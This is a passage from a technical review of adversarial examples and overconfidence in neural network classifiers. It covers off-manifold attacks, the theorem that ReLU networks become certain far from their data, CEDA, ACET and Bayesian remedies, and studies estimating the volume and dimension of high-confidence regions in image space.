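Deep networks are not linear, though a ReLU network consists of many linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, and that the path between them is less linear than a path in a random direction. It treats this as refuting the linear explanation of adversarial examples. But the change in output can still build up across many pieces if the slope stays roughly the same from one to the next. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves that the slope does stay roughly the same in directions perpendicular to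 the data, for two-layer networks trained on data in a subspace.

If this argument is right, images with more pixels should be easier to attack. Haldar and colleagues trained networks to tell dogs from churches at several resolutions. Going from 64 to 320 pixels a side multiplied the number of inputs by 25, while one estimate of the data's own dimension rose only from 20.9 to 22.8. Accuracy stayed around 99%, but the networks became easier to fool with a given change per pixel. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to the growing number of directions outside the data. The formula εan also implies that networks with more inputs are easier to fool, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

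In *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found the same trend across many datasets and network designs. They leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or from the networks.

### A dataset with a known manifold

Nobody can measure exactly how far an adversarial example lies from the manifold of ordinary photographs. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, therefore made a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold they knew. It contains the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. For a given letter and font, six numbers determine the image.

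They trained convolutional networks on these letters and attacked them, changing each pixel by up to 0.3. For each adversarial example, they then searched for the six numbers that gave the closest letter. This was almost always the original letter, and its distance from the adversarial example was about the size of the change. The attacks had therefore moved the images off the manifold in an almost perpendicular direction.

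The measurement shows where adversarial examples lie, but it is weaker evidence for a special mechanism than it may appear. The images have 784 pixels and the surface has only six dimensions, so more than 99% of the length of a small random step would also lie outside the surface.

Stutz and colleagues also explain why an attack that follows the gradient would leave the manifold. A well-trained network has a loss close to zero all along the manifold. If the loss barely changes along the manifold, its gradient must point almost entirely out of it. The argument also works for curved manifolds, but it doesn't show how steep the gradient is. In a later study, *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024), adversarial examples closer to the manifold tended to raise the loss less.

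Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues found them by adjusting the six numbers instead of the pixels, though they were much harder to find. For handwritten characters, where a generative model approximated the unknown manifold, one such change removed the tail of an 8. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites these examples as evidence that leaving the manifold can't be the full explanation.

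Stutz and colleagues varied the training set from 250 to 40,000 images of letters. As test accuracy improved, attacks along the manifold succeeded less often, while ordinary attacks worked about as well as before. So the extra images improved the networks' behaviour on the manifold but hardly constrained it elsewhere.

Training on the on-manifold adversarial examples improved accuracy on normal letters, especially when there were few training images. The benefit depended on knowing the manifold well. When a generative model was used to approximate the manifold, the gain was smaller for handwritten characters and disappeared for pictures of clothing. Training on ordinary adversarial examples made the networks more robust, but they needed about one and a half to two times as much data to reach the same accuracy.

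### Curved manifolds and faint variation

Real images don't lie in a linear subspace, so the frozen-weight result can't apply to them exactly. A curved manifold can have few dimensions and still span the whole space around it. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional, but no direction in its plane is perpendicular to all its points, so a network trained on points around the circle would have no frozen weights in that plane.

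When the training data lie on a curved manifold, the loss still does not constrain the network's slope away from it. If the data lie on the circle x² + y² = 1, for example, adding any multiple of x² + y² − 1 to a classifier's logit changes nothing at the training points, where the added term is zero, but can give the logit any slope in the direction away from the circle. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, make the same point about the internal states of language models, and add that the slopes in trained networks are not arbitrary, since regularisation and the network's design shape them. There is still no proof that training leaves a steep slope in the curved case, which Melamed and colleagues list as an open problem.

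Images also vary a little in most directions, so many weights change slowly instead of staying frozen. Melamed and colleagues report that 153 of MNIST's 784 directions account for 95% of the variation, as do 216 of CIFAR-10's 3,072. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) prove in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* that, for linear classifiers, learning time grows with the square of the ratio between the data's spreads in different directions, so a direction in which the data vary a tenth as much takes about 100 times as many steps to learn.

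This matters when the classifier needs the faint directions. Their example is telling birds from insects. Wing length separates most of them, but a few insects have longer wings than a hummingbird, and only a beak distinguishes the birds from those insects. A network can quickly reach a low loss using wing length, but it needs far more training to use beaks properly. Until then, its boundary may lie very close to some of the data.

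Their networks did become harder to fool over hundreds of extra passes through the data. They report about 80% accuracy on MNIST under changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, compared with the 3.5% that earlier work had found for ordinary training. Those figures probably overstate the gain, because the attack follows the gradient of the loss, which can become too small to follow after very long training even if adversarial examples still exist nearby.

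Leftover weights also do not explain why many different networks often mislabel the same adversarial example, a pattern that Goodfellow and colleagues point out. The direction in the theorem of Melamed and colleagues comes from one network's random starting weights, so a second network with its own random start would have an almost unrelated direction. Ilyas and colleagues argue instead that some of these directions carry real signal. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises their view as saying that networks rely on features that predict the label well but that small changes to the input can disrupt.

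## Why ReLU networks become certain far from their data

Leftover weights and faint variation help explain mistakes close to real images, but certainty far from the data comes simply from the shape of the logits. In the one-dimensional example, the logit 3x is a straight line, so confidence keeps rising with distance. A deep ReLU network can bend its logits many times, but only finitely many, so in any direction they eventually follow straight lines. When one logit has a larger slope than the others, the gap between them keeps growing. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that confidence then tends to 100% in almost every direction.

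### The last region along a ray

For a fixed pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, each layer is an affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant) of the one before, so the whole network is an affine function of its input. The inputs that produce a given pattern form a polytope, a convex region with flat sides, and a finite number of these polytopes cover the input space. Within each one, the logit of class k is v_k·x + a_k, where v_k is a list of slopes and a_k is a constant. This holds for fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, and for average and max pooling.

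Take a small network with one input and two classes, A and B, whose logit for A exceeds its logit for B by

z = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 2)

The bends at 0 and 2 divide the x-axis into three regions. The difference z is 0 for negative x, rises to 4 at x = 2, and equals 6 − x for all larger x. Suppose the training data lie between 0 and 8, with class A below 6 and class B above. The network is 88.1% confident in B at x = 8, the edge of the data, and 99.995% confident at x = 16.

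The theorem applies when no two classes have identical slopes in any polytope. In that case, for almost every input x, there is a class whose predicted probability at αx tends to 1 as the factor α grows.

To prove this, Hein and colleagues follow the ray from the origin through x. A straight line that leaves a convex region can't re-enter it, so the ray crosses each polytope at most once. Since there are finitely many polytopes, it must eventually stay in one. Let k be the class with the largest slope v_k·x along the ray in that last polytope. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the exponential of its logit gives

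p_k = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(α(v_j − v_k)·x + a_j − a_k))

where the sum runs over all the other classes j. Each (v_j − v_k)·x is negative, so every exponential shrinks to 0 as α grows, and p_k tends to 1. The argument fails only in directions where two classes tie for the largest slope, and those directions have no volume.

The proof doesn't use the training data, so it applies to networks with random weights as well as trained ones. The ray could start from a training image instead of the origin. But the theorem doesn't give the distance at which confidence becomes high, and confidence can fall first. In the small network, it drops from 98.2% at x = 2 to 50% at x = 6 before rising again.

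The small network also shows how the condition can fail. For negative x both units are off, so both classes have a slope of 0 and confidence stays at 50%. Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network is very unlikely to have such ties in all its outer polytopes, and they know of no way to train a network to have them.

### Why rescaling the logits cannot help

Temperature scaling shrinks the logits and their slopes, but the slopes remain unequal. Dividing the logits by 10 lowers the small network's confidence at x = 16 from 99.995% to 73.1%, but confidence returns to 99.995% by x = 106. The same scaling lowers confidence at x = 2, within the data, to 59.9%. Refusing to label low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because the network is highly confident about inputs far from the data.

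Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) tested this in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, using networks that each separated two easily confused classes. They multiplied images of uniform noise by 100, which put the pixel values far outside the valid range. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on these inputs was 98.9%, and temperature scaling lowered it to 97.6%.

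A radial basis function (RBF) network behaves quite differently, even with the same softmax and the same loss. Its logits depend on the distance to each training example x_i:

f_k(x) = Σ w_ki exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²)

Far from all the examples, every term is close to 0, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues prove that every probability is within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest example is at least

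(1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε))

where A is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. For ten classes with γ = 1 and A = 100, all the probabilities lie between 9% and 11% at any distance beyond 2.64. Making the weights ten times larger only moves this distance to 3.04. Certainty far from the data therefore comes from the ReLU network's straight lines, and the softmax and the loss don't force it.

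### Smooth units and layer normalisation

Many current networks, including most transformers, use smooth units such as GELU or Swish instead of ReLUs. The theorem doesn't directly cover these units, because they have no exactly straight pieces. But far from zero they behave much like ReLUs, as *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) notes. A GELU's output never differs from a ReLU's by more than about 0.17, so the logits of a GELU network stay within a fixed distance of those of a ReLU network with the same weights. If the gaps between logits grow without limit in the ReLU network, they also do so in the GELU network, and its confidence tends to 1.

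Experiments also show near-linear growth outside the training data. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 GELU networks to reproduce the curve y = x² between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the outputs of 14 networks grew without limit in both directions, along nearly straight lines. Sigmoid units level off, so the output of a network built from them approaches a constant instead.

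The proof no longer works for networks with layer normalisation. For each input, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. The values 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do 100, 200 and 300. Enlarging an input therefore has almost no effect after a certain point. Batch normalisation uses a fixed mean and standard deviation after training, so it is affine and the theorem still applies.

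Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps its expected output bounded at any distance from the data. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. The proof is for infinitely wide networks that minimise squared error, and it extends to GELU and Swish activations. It depends on training by gradient descent, because no single bound holds for all the weights that fit the training data equally well.

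Bounded logits can still give high confidence, since with two classes a difference of 7 between the logits is enough for 99.9%. ViT-B/16, the transformer that was easiest to fool with pixel noise, has both GELUs and layer normalisation.

### What happens inside the pixel range

The theorem assumes inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values lie between 0 and 1 (or 0 and 255). This limits how far a valid image can be from the data, so the theorem doesn't by itself explain fooling images.

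Within the valid range, confidence can also fall with distance from the training data. Rocha and colleagues discuss experiments by Kang and colleagues on eight datasets, in which networks tended towards a constant prediction as inputs became less like the training data. The constant was close to the best single prediction for the whole training set, which is 10% for each class if a classifier has ten equally common classes.

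Hein and colleagues tested how far their networks were from the theorem's limit by multiplying images of uniform noise by a growing factor until confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and 28.1 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

They then clipped the enlarged images back to valid pixel values. Confidence stayed above 95% on 98.7% of the clipped images for MNIST, and on at least 99.8% for each of the other three datasets. Brightening noise can therefore produce valid images that a network labels with near certainty, without using gradients.

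Clipping weakens this evidence for the theorem because it moves the images off the ray. At a factor of 8.1, it sets every value above 0.12 to the maximum, which affects about 88% of the values in uniform noise. The clipped images are mostly white with scattered darker specks, and the networks may be responding to that pattern.

### Training for low confidence on noise

Since they couldn't remove the problem without changing the architecture, Hein and colleagues tried to keep confidence low at least on valid images. Their simpler method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds noise images to the training set and penalises confidence on them. The loss is

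L = average of −log p_y(x) over training images + λ · average of log c(z) over noise images

where p_y(x) is the probability of the correct label and c(z) is the network's confidence on a noise image z. With ten classes, log c(z) ranges from 0 at full confidence down to −2.30 when all the classes are equally likely.

Half the noise images were training images with their pixels shuffled, and half were uniform noise. Both kinds were blurred, and their contrast was stretched to the full range. With λ = 1, half of each training batch was noise.

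Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) looks for the worst case near each noise image. It replaces log c(z) with

max log c(u), over all u within 0.3 of z in every pixel

Each training step uses 40 steps of gradient ascent to search for the u with the highest confidence, then trains the network to be less confident there. The tests used a 200-step search. The table gives average confidence for CIFAR-10 networks.

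| Input | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Blurred noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise optimised for high confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

CEDA made the network almost completely unsure about noise, but near each noise image there was still another image that the network labelled with near certainty. Retraining on fooling images had given the same narrow protection. ACET lowered confidence throughout these neighbourhoods without reducing accuracy on real photographs. On MNIST, CEDA alone was enough, and the network's confidence on optimised noise was 10.2%.

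Neither method helped with photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training data than noise does. ACET lowered confidence on adversarial examples even though it never trains on them, but too little to be useful for detecting them. A randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test image got higher confidence than a randomly chosen adversarial example only 51% of the time.

The theorem still applies to a network trained with ACET. Enlarging noise still brought the network to 99.9% confidence, although the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST. On CIFAR-100 the median factor stayed at 9.9, but the share of clipped images with confidence above 95% fell from 99.8% to 0%. A network can therefore avoid high confidence on valid images and still be no better than before outside the valid range. On house numbers, ACET still left half of the clipped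 images above 95%.

### Outliers close to the data

Noise covers the space of images very thinly. An alternative is to train on outliers just beyond the edge of the data, in the hope that low confidence there will spread outwards. Lee and colleagues proposed this in 2018, using a generator to produce the outliers. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) argues that low confidence is unlikely to spread in a ReLU network. Farther out in each outer polytope, confidence in the class with the steepest slope approaches 100% unless classes tie for the steepest slope, and training on nearby outliers doesn't require such ties.

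They tested this in two dimensions on two round clusters of points, centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0). They trained a network to be confident on the clusters and unsure on a band of outliers around them. The network was still highly confident at many points farther away, within a square running from −50 to 50 on each axis. Sigmoid networks had the same problem to a lesser degree. When the training outliers came from the whole square, confidence was low throughout it.

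An extra "reject" class worked using only outliers near the data. Far-away inputs get the reject label if that class has the steepest slope, so the method doesn't need a tie between classes. Vernekar and colleagues can't guarantee that training will produce that slope, and the method depends on surrounding the data with outliers. The generator that Lee and colleagues proposed left gaps in the band of outliers even in two dimensions.

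A follow-up, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019), built the outliers from a model of the data manifold. Some were training images with a small change perpendicular to the manifold, and others lay on the manifold near the edge of the data. With each detector's threshold set to accept 95% of MNIST digits, the new classifier accepted 1.6% of handwritten letters, compared with 31.0% for the method of Lee and colleagues. But the follow-up didn't include a search for new fooling images, which LeNet's extra class had failed to stop even after many rounds of retraining.

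Vernekar and colleagues extend their objection to CEDA and ACET, the methods of Hein and colleagues, because these also train for equal probabilities. The objection holds for unbounded inputs, as the enlarged noise shows. It is weaker for valid images, because CEDA and ACET use noise from across the pixel range, not just from the edge of the data.

### Classifiers with a guarantee

A classifier can have provably low confidence far away if something besides the ReLU network's logits determines its confidence. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combine the network with two simple density models, one for the training data and one for outliers. With M classes, the probability of class y becomes

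p(y|x) = (p_net(y|x) · p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x)/M) / (p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x))

where p_net is the network's own probability, and p_in and p_out are the densities of the training data and the outliers. Where the training density is much higher, the result is close to the network's own probability. Where the outlier density is much higher, it is close to 1/M. Both densities are sums of bell curves, and Meinke and Hein require every outlier curve to be wider than every training curve. Far from the data, the outlier density therefore always dominates, and confidence provably tends to 1/M. The network's label never changes.

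In the one-dimensional example with logit 3x, if λ = 1 and the outliers follow a single bell curve centred at 0 with variance 6, confidence at x = 4 falls from over 99.999% to 50.3%. At x = 1, the centre of a class, it falls from 95.3% to 78.6%, because the two densities overlap heavily in one dimension. For images, the drop in confidence near the training data is much smaller. When other researchers later tested the method on CIFAR-10, average confidence on test images fell from 98.0% to 97.3%.

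The formula can also guarantee low confidence throughout a neighbourhood of an image. For each of 200 noise images, Meinke and Hein computed a surrounding region in which their method's confidence could not exceed 1.1 divided by the number of classes, or 11% for ten classes. They then searched these regions for images that other methods would label with more confidence than a typical test image. The search always succeeded against an ordinary network, on all five datasets. It also always succeeded against outlier exposure, which trains for low confidence on a large collection of unrelated photographs, even though that method was among the best at detecting ordinary unfamiliar images. It succeeded at most 3.5% of the time against ACET.

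*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) uses a similar construction but replaces the densities with a second network that separates training data from outliers. The resulting classifier's confidence also provably decreases far from the training data.

Kristiadi and colleagues leave the trained network alone and account for uncertainty about its weights. Their simplest version replaces the last layer's weights with a normal distribution centred on the trained values, then averages the predictions. For a single weight with mean m and standard deviation s, the logit mx becomes approximately

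z = mx / √(1 + πs²x²/8)

For large x, the numerator and denominator of z both grow in proportion to x, so z levels off at m/(s√(π/8)) instead of growing forever. Confidence therefore has a limit below 100%, which Kristiadi and colleagues prove for two classes.

That limit is low only if the weights are uncertain enough. With m = 3, it is 83.1% for s = 3, 99.2% for s = 1 and above 99.9999% for s = 0.3. In experiments on noise multiplied by 2,000, the method cut confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for a ten-class CIFAR-10 network, but only from 100% to 99.9% for MNIST. Treating the weights of all layers as uncertain brought the MNIST figure down to 55.6%. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) later added infinitely many ReLU features to remove the remaining overconfidence.

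### Training on blends of images

These guarantees apply far from the data, but many of the unfamiliar images a classifier meets in use are ordinary photographs. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) return to training on outliers near the data, but choose them in a new way, using optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another.

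1. Train an autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short code (256 numbers for small images) and rebuilds the image from it.
2. Use optimal transport to divide the space of codes into cells, one for each training image, with equal probability in each.
3. Find neighbouring cells whose training codes point in very different directions, and keep the 10% of boundaries with the largest angles.
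4. Blend the two training codes on either side of such a boundary, and turn the result back into an image.
5. Fill half of each training batch with these blends, and train the classifier to give every class the same probability on them.

For a CIFAR-10 network, this cut average confidence on house numbers from 84.2% to 13.2%, and on CIFAR-100 photographs from 86.0% to 64.8%. Test error rose from 5.8% to 7.5%. Confidence on uniform noise fell from 87.5% to 10.0%, even though the blends were closer to real CIFAR-10 images than the outliers of any other method compared. So low confidence near the data can spread to distant valid images, despite the two-dimensional result.

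ACET was still better on optimised noise, with 10.0% confidence compared with 26.4% for the blends. But on house numbers its confidence was 82.2% in these tests, far above the 26.3% that Hein and colleagues reported. Differences in network and training evidently matter a great deal, so comparing figures across papers is risky.

The gains were much smaller on ImageNet. Average confidence on five collections of unfamiliar photographs fell by about 3 to 9 percentage points, and test error rose from 23.9% to 26.4%. The network's average confidence on ordinary ImageNet photographs also rose, from 79.7% to 88.9%, although its accuracy was only 73.6%.

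## How much of image space the high-confidence regions fill

The searches that find fooling images don't measure how large the high-confidence regions are. The regions could be sparse in the sense that random images rarely land in them, that they extend in only a few directions, or that most images lie far from them. These properties usually occur together in two or three dimensions, but in thousands of dimensions a region can contain almost none of the possible images and still pass close to nearly all of them. Researchers have measured the regions' volume, dimension and distance from other images, and the results look contradictory unless one treats these as separate properties.

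### Counting images by their logit

A region's volume is the share of all possible images that fall in it. If the share is large, it is easy to estimate by feeding the network random images and counting how many fall in the region. If only one image in 10¹⁰⁰ does, the count will almost certainly be zero.

*Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) adapts a method that the physicists Wang and Landau devised to estimate how many states of a physical system have each energy. It treats each image as a state and its logit as the energy. The algorithm divides the logits into narrow ranges and keeps two numbers for each: S, a running estimate of the logarithm of the number of images in that range, and H, a count of recent visits to it.

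1. Choose a starting image, and set S and H to 0 for every range.
2. Propose a change to a pixel.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, exp(S_old − S_new)), where S_old and S_new are the values of S for the logits before and after the change. A further factor corrects for any bias in which changes the algorithm proposes.
4. Add a fixed amount to S, and 1 to H, in the current image's range.
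5. Once the visits are roughly even across the ranges, reset H to 0, halve the amount added to S, and return to step 2.

If one range holds a million images and another holds one, the algorithm at first spends nearly all its time in the large range. Each visit raises S there, which makes the algorithm more likely to leave and less likely to come back. Visits even out when the two values of S differ by 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. The difference in S therefore gives the ratio between the two counts.

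In the original algorithm, each proposal sets a random pixel to a random value. This almost never makes static look more like a digit, so in 60 million steps, which took about ten days, the search explored only logits from −55 to −53 on a digit network. Liu and colleagues use the network's gradient to propose changes that lead towards rarely visited logits. Their version covered the range from −55 to 18 in two rounds.

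They checked the method on black-and-white images of 5 by 5 pixels. There are only 2²⁵ of these, or about 34 million, so they ran a small network on every one. The sampler's estimate matched the full count almost exactly. However, the check doesn't test the method on extreme ratios, because no range of logits could hold more than 34 million times as many images as another.

### A network that labels almost everything 0

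The main experiment used a small convolutional network that told handwritten 0s from 1s with 97.8% accuracy. Its single logit was positive for a 1 and negative for a 0. Real digits had logits between −20 and 12. Most of the 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images look like static, and these had logits near −55, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻²⁴ for a 1. The network therefore classified static as a 0 with far higher confidence than it did any real 0.

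The number of images fell steadily as the logit rose. Liu and colleagues estimate that images with a logit of −20 are e²⁰⁰⁰ times rarer than those at the peak, and images with a logit of 18 are e⁵⁵⁰⁰ times rarer. The second figure can't be right, because there are only about e⁴³⁴⁷ possible images, and the ratio can't exceed that if even one image has a logit of 18. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that their combined method converges, and it evidently hadn't converged at high logits. The location of the peak, near −55, is more reliable, since the original algorithm also stayed close to that value.

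They looked at hundreds of sampled images and could not recognise a single digit. As the logit rose, more of the images had black backgrounds, so the network may rely on the background to recognise a 1. They suggest that noise gets the label 0 because it is closer to real 0s than to real 1s, but its average distances to the two differ by less than 4%. The peak is probably so narrow because the network's last step before the logit averages each feature over the whole image, and these averages hardly differ between images of random noise.

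They also tried a deeper network, ResNet-18, which labelled every test digit correctly. The first round of sampling found logits from about −220 to −33, where the count dropped abruptly, and they had to sample the range from −30 to 20 separately. The estimates had not converged, and the researchers drew no conclusions from them about how common each logit is.

The convolutional network's high-confidence region for 0 fills almost the whole space, while its region for 1 fills almost none of it. Other networks also labeled plain noise unevenly, and some unevenness is unavoidable. An image can have a probability above 50% for at most one class, so the shares of the space where each class exceeds that threshold can't add up to more than 100%. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the average share is at most 0.1%.

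### Scoring a network on every possible image

Counts by logit also make it possible to estimate how often a network is right across all possible images. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OMNIINPUT*, did this by having people score sampled images on how much they looked like a 1, from 0 to 1. For a given logit threshold, the precision is the average score of all images above it:

precision = Σ r(z)ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z)

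Both sums run over the logits z above the threshold. Here ρ(z) is the estimated number of images with logit z, and r(z) is the average score of the sampled images with that logit.

The most common logits dominate this average. If there are a thousand times as many images with a logit of 10 as with a logit of 11, and only those at 11 look like 1s, the precision for both together is about 0.1%. In practice ρ(z) often falls much faster than that, so precision depends almost entirely on the images just above the threshold.

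Networks with nearly the same test accuracy got very different scores.

| Network | Test accuracy | Average score at high logits |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 97.87% | 0 (logits 9 to 12) |
| Fully connected network | 99.95% | 0.48 to 0.73 (logits 14 to 17) |
| ResNet trained with added noise | 99.95% | 0.83 to 0.90 (logits 40 to 43) |

With about 50 images per logit, a few in every hundred could still be recognisable digits even when the average score is 0. The fully connected network's images looked like 0s with black and white swapped, which leaves a bright patch in the middle. That patch may be why people often accepted them as 1s.

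The ResNet's images looked like noisy 1s, so training with noise may have helped. But the sampler had not worked well on an ordinary ResNet, so there is no baseline for comparison. A convolutional network trained with added noise also still had a precision close to zero. Precision describes typical images at each logit, so even a high score doesn't rule out fooling images that a search could find.

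The method gave similar results for small photographs. A ResNet that distinguished airplanes from cars with 93% accuracy had almost no precision, although the counts in that run had not converged. For networks trained on all the classes of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, near-certain outputs were common across the image space, but in the digit experiments the logits of real test images were rare. The sampled images showed nothing recognisable.

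Liu and colleagues also tested a language model trained to tell positive from negative reviews. The model gave a logit of 7, or 99.9% confidence in a positive review, to inputs such as "brave searing vivid nbl restoring uploaded sleeps loyalists". Its output seemed to depend mainly on a few positive words and not on grammar.

### Cutting image space with random planes

A region can extend in many directions and still have little volume, as a sheet of paper does. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) estimated how many directions a high-confidence region extends in by testing how easily a random cut through image space hits it.

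In three dimensions, a random line usually hits a plane but misses another line. More generally, two flat subspaces of dimensions a and b usually meet in a space of D dimensions if a + b is at least D. So if a random flat subspace needs at least d dimensions to hit a region reliably, the region's effective dimension is about D − d.

For each cut, Fort and colleagues started from a training image outside the target class and chose d random directions. Moving only along those directions, they searched for the image with the highest probability of the target class. They repeated this with many cuts and found the value of d at which the search typically reached 50%.

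For a CIFAR-10 network with over 90% accuracy, fewer than 72 random directions were enough to reach a high-confidence region for every class. Each region therefore had an effective dimension above 3,000, out of 3,072. A second network trained from different random weights gave similar results, and starting from other kinds of images made no difference.

The random cuts measure effective dimension, which describes how wide the region of images above 50% confidence looks from the starting image. The region's ordinary dimension is always 3,072, because confidence varies continuously and a small enough step in any direction keeps an image above the threshold.

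To make this precise, project the region onto a sphere of radius 1 centred on the starting image, which keeps each point's direction and discards its distance. The projection's Gaussian width is

w = the average, over random g, of the largest value of g·x

where g is a list of D normally distributed random numbers and x ranges over the projection. Gordon's escape theorem shows that a random cut will probably miss the region if w² is well below D − d. Fort and colleagues therefore define the effective dimension as w².

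For a flat subspace of n dimensions, w² is about n, the correct value. For a ball of radius r whose centre is a distance R away, it is about D(r/R)². If r is a tenth of R, a ball in the 3,072-dimensional space has an effective dimension of only about 31, even though the ball extends in every direction. A half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, has an effective dimension of nearly 3,072 at any distance, because almost any line eventually crosses the boundary.

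The half-space matters here because the published procedure has no step that keeps pixel values in the valid range. Some images the cuts found may therefore lie outside that range, where ReLU networks become certain far enough out in almost every direction. If so, the result overstates how widely the regions extend among images with valid pixel values.

The effective dimension was higher for wider networks and larger training sets, and much lower for networks trained on random labels. Averaging the outputs of several networks lowered it, roughly in proportion to the number of networks when there were few. This is probably because the average is high only where the networks agree, so a cut has to hit several regions at once.

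### The spread of images found by gradient ascent

A 2026 study estimated the dimension of a class's high-confidence region, defined as all inputs that the classifier assigns to the class with at least 90% confidence. The researchers sampled the region by running gradient ascent from uniform noise, with clipping, until confidence reached the threshold. They then used two methods to estimate the dimension from up to a million of the resulting images.

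The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread across directions. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, it is

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

Samples that vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others have a ratio of 10. If one direction has far more variance than the rest, the ratio is close to 1.

The other estimate uses each sample's two nearest neighbours. In a space of d dimensions, the second neighbour is typically 2^(1/d) times as far away as the nearest, which is twice as far in one dimension but only 7% farther in ten. The researchers can therefore estimate the dimension from the ratio of the two distances. The method underestimates the dimension of high-dimensional data unless it has an enormous number of samples, so they treat its results as lower bounds.

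For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the sampled images spanned about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. Real photographs of a single class spanned about 10 dimensions by participation ratio and about 24 by a nearest-neighbour estimate. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the sampled images spanned more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, according to the study, networks confidently assign exponentially more images to a concept than people do.

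CLIP gave similar results when the target was a caption, such as "a photo of a bedroom". The search also found images that matched the meaningless caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The samples for every caption looked like noise.

The study then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks that differed in their robustness to adversarial examples. Samples from the more robust networks were lower-dimensional, with a participation ratio of about 250 for the most robust. That is still far above the ratio for real photographs, though a few samples from the most robust networks were recognisable.

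### Whether the samples inherit the noise's dimension

The main weakness of these estimates is that the starting noise already varies equally in all directions. If gradient ascent changes each image only slightly, the results will still vary in nearly all directions, whatever the shape of the region.

A calculation shows how serious this is. For N samples of pure uniform noise with D values each, the expected participation ratio is about

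D / (1 + D/N)

With a million samples, this is 3,063 for CIFAR-10-sized images and about 130,800 for ImageNet-sized ones. Both are very close to the reported results for ordinary networks, so the measurements don't distinguish the images found by the search from the noise it started with. The result for the meaningless caption supports this, since the search returned varied noise even when there was no concept to measure.

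In a partial control in the study's appendices, the researchers repeated the search from real photographs of other classes, with trucks as the target. The distance to the resulting images was slightly shorter than from noise, but the researchers did not report the dimension. In an informal test, another researcher started from images of a single uniform colour and found a participation ratio of about 3. This is expected if the resulting images inherit their dimension from the starting images, because three numbers determine a uniform colour.

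Another problem with the comparison to real photographs is that the study sets the network's whole high-confidence region against a collection of photographs, which leaves out many other images that people would recognise. A photograph of a cat still looks like a cat with faint noise added in any of the 3,072 directions, so the set of images that people recognise as cats also has full dimension. In the same informal test, adding noise that left the images recognisable to people raised both dimension estimates to about 250.

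Volume and dimension therefore need separate evidence. The speckled MNIST digits described earlier vary in all 784 directions but make up almost none of the possible images. A network's region may well be much larger than the set of images people would accept, but comparing 3,060 dimensions with 10 doesn't show how much larger.

Estimates for real photographs also differ. Fort and colleagues reported a participation ratio of about 260 for single classes of CIFAR-10, rather than 10, but they also found that 98 directions accounted for 90% of the variance. Under the formula above, this would limit the ratio to about 121, so they must have calculated it differently or made an error.

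The two studies also found opposite relationships between robustness and dimension. In the 2022 study, networks that were more robust to noise and other random corruptions had higher-dimensional regions, while in the 2026 study, networks that were robust to adversarial examples had lower-dimensional ones. These are different kinds of robustness, but Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that they usually improve together.

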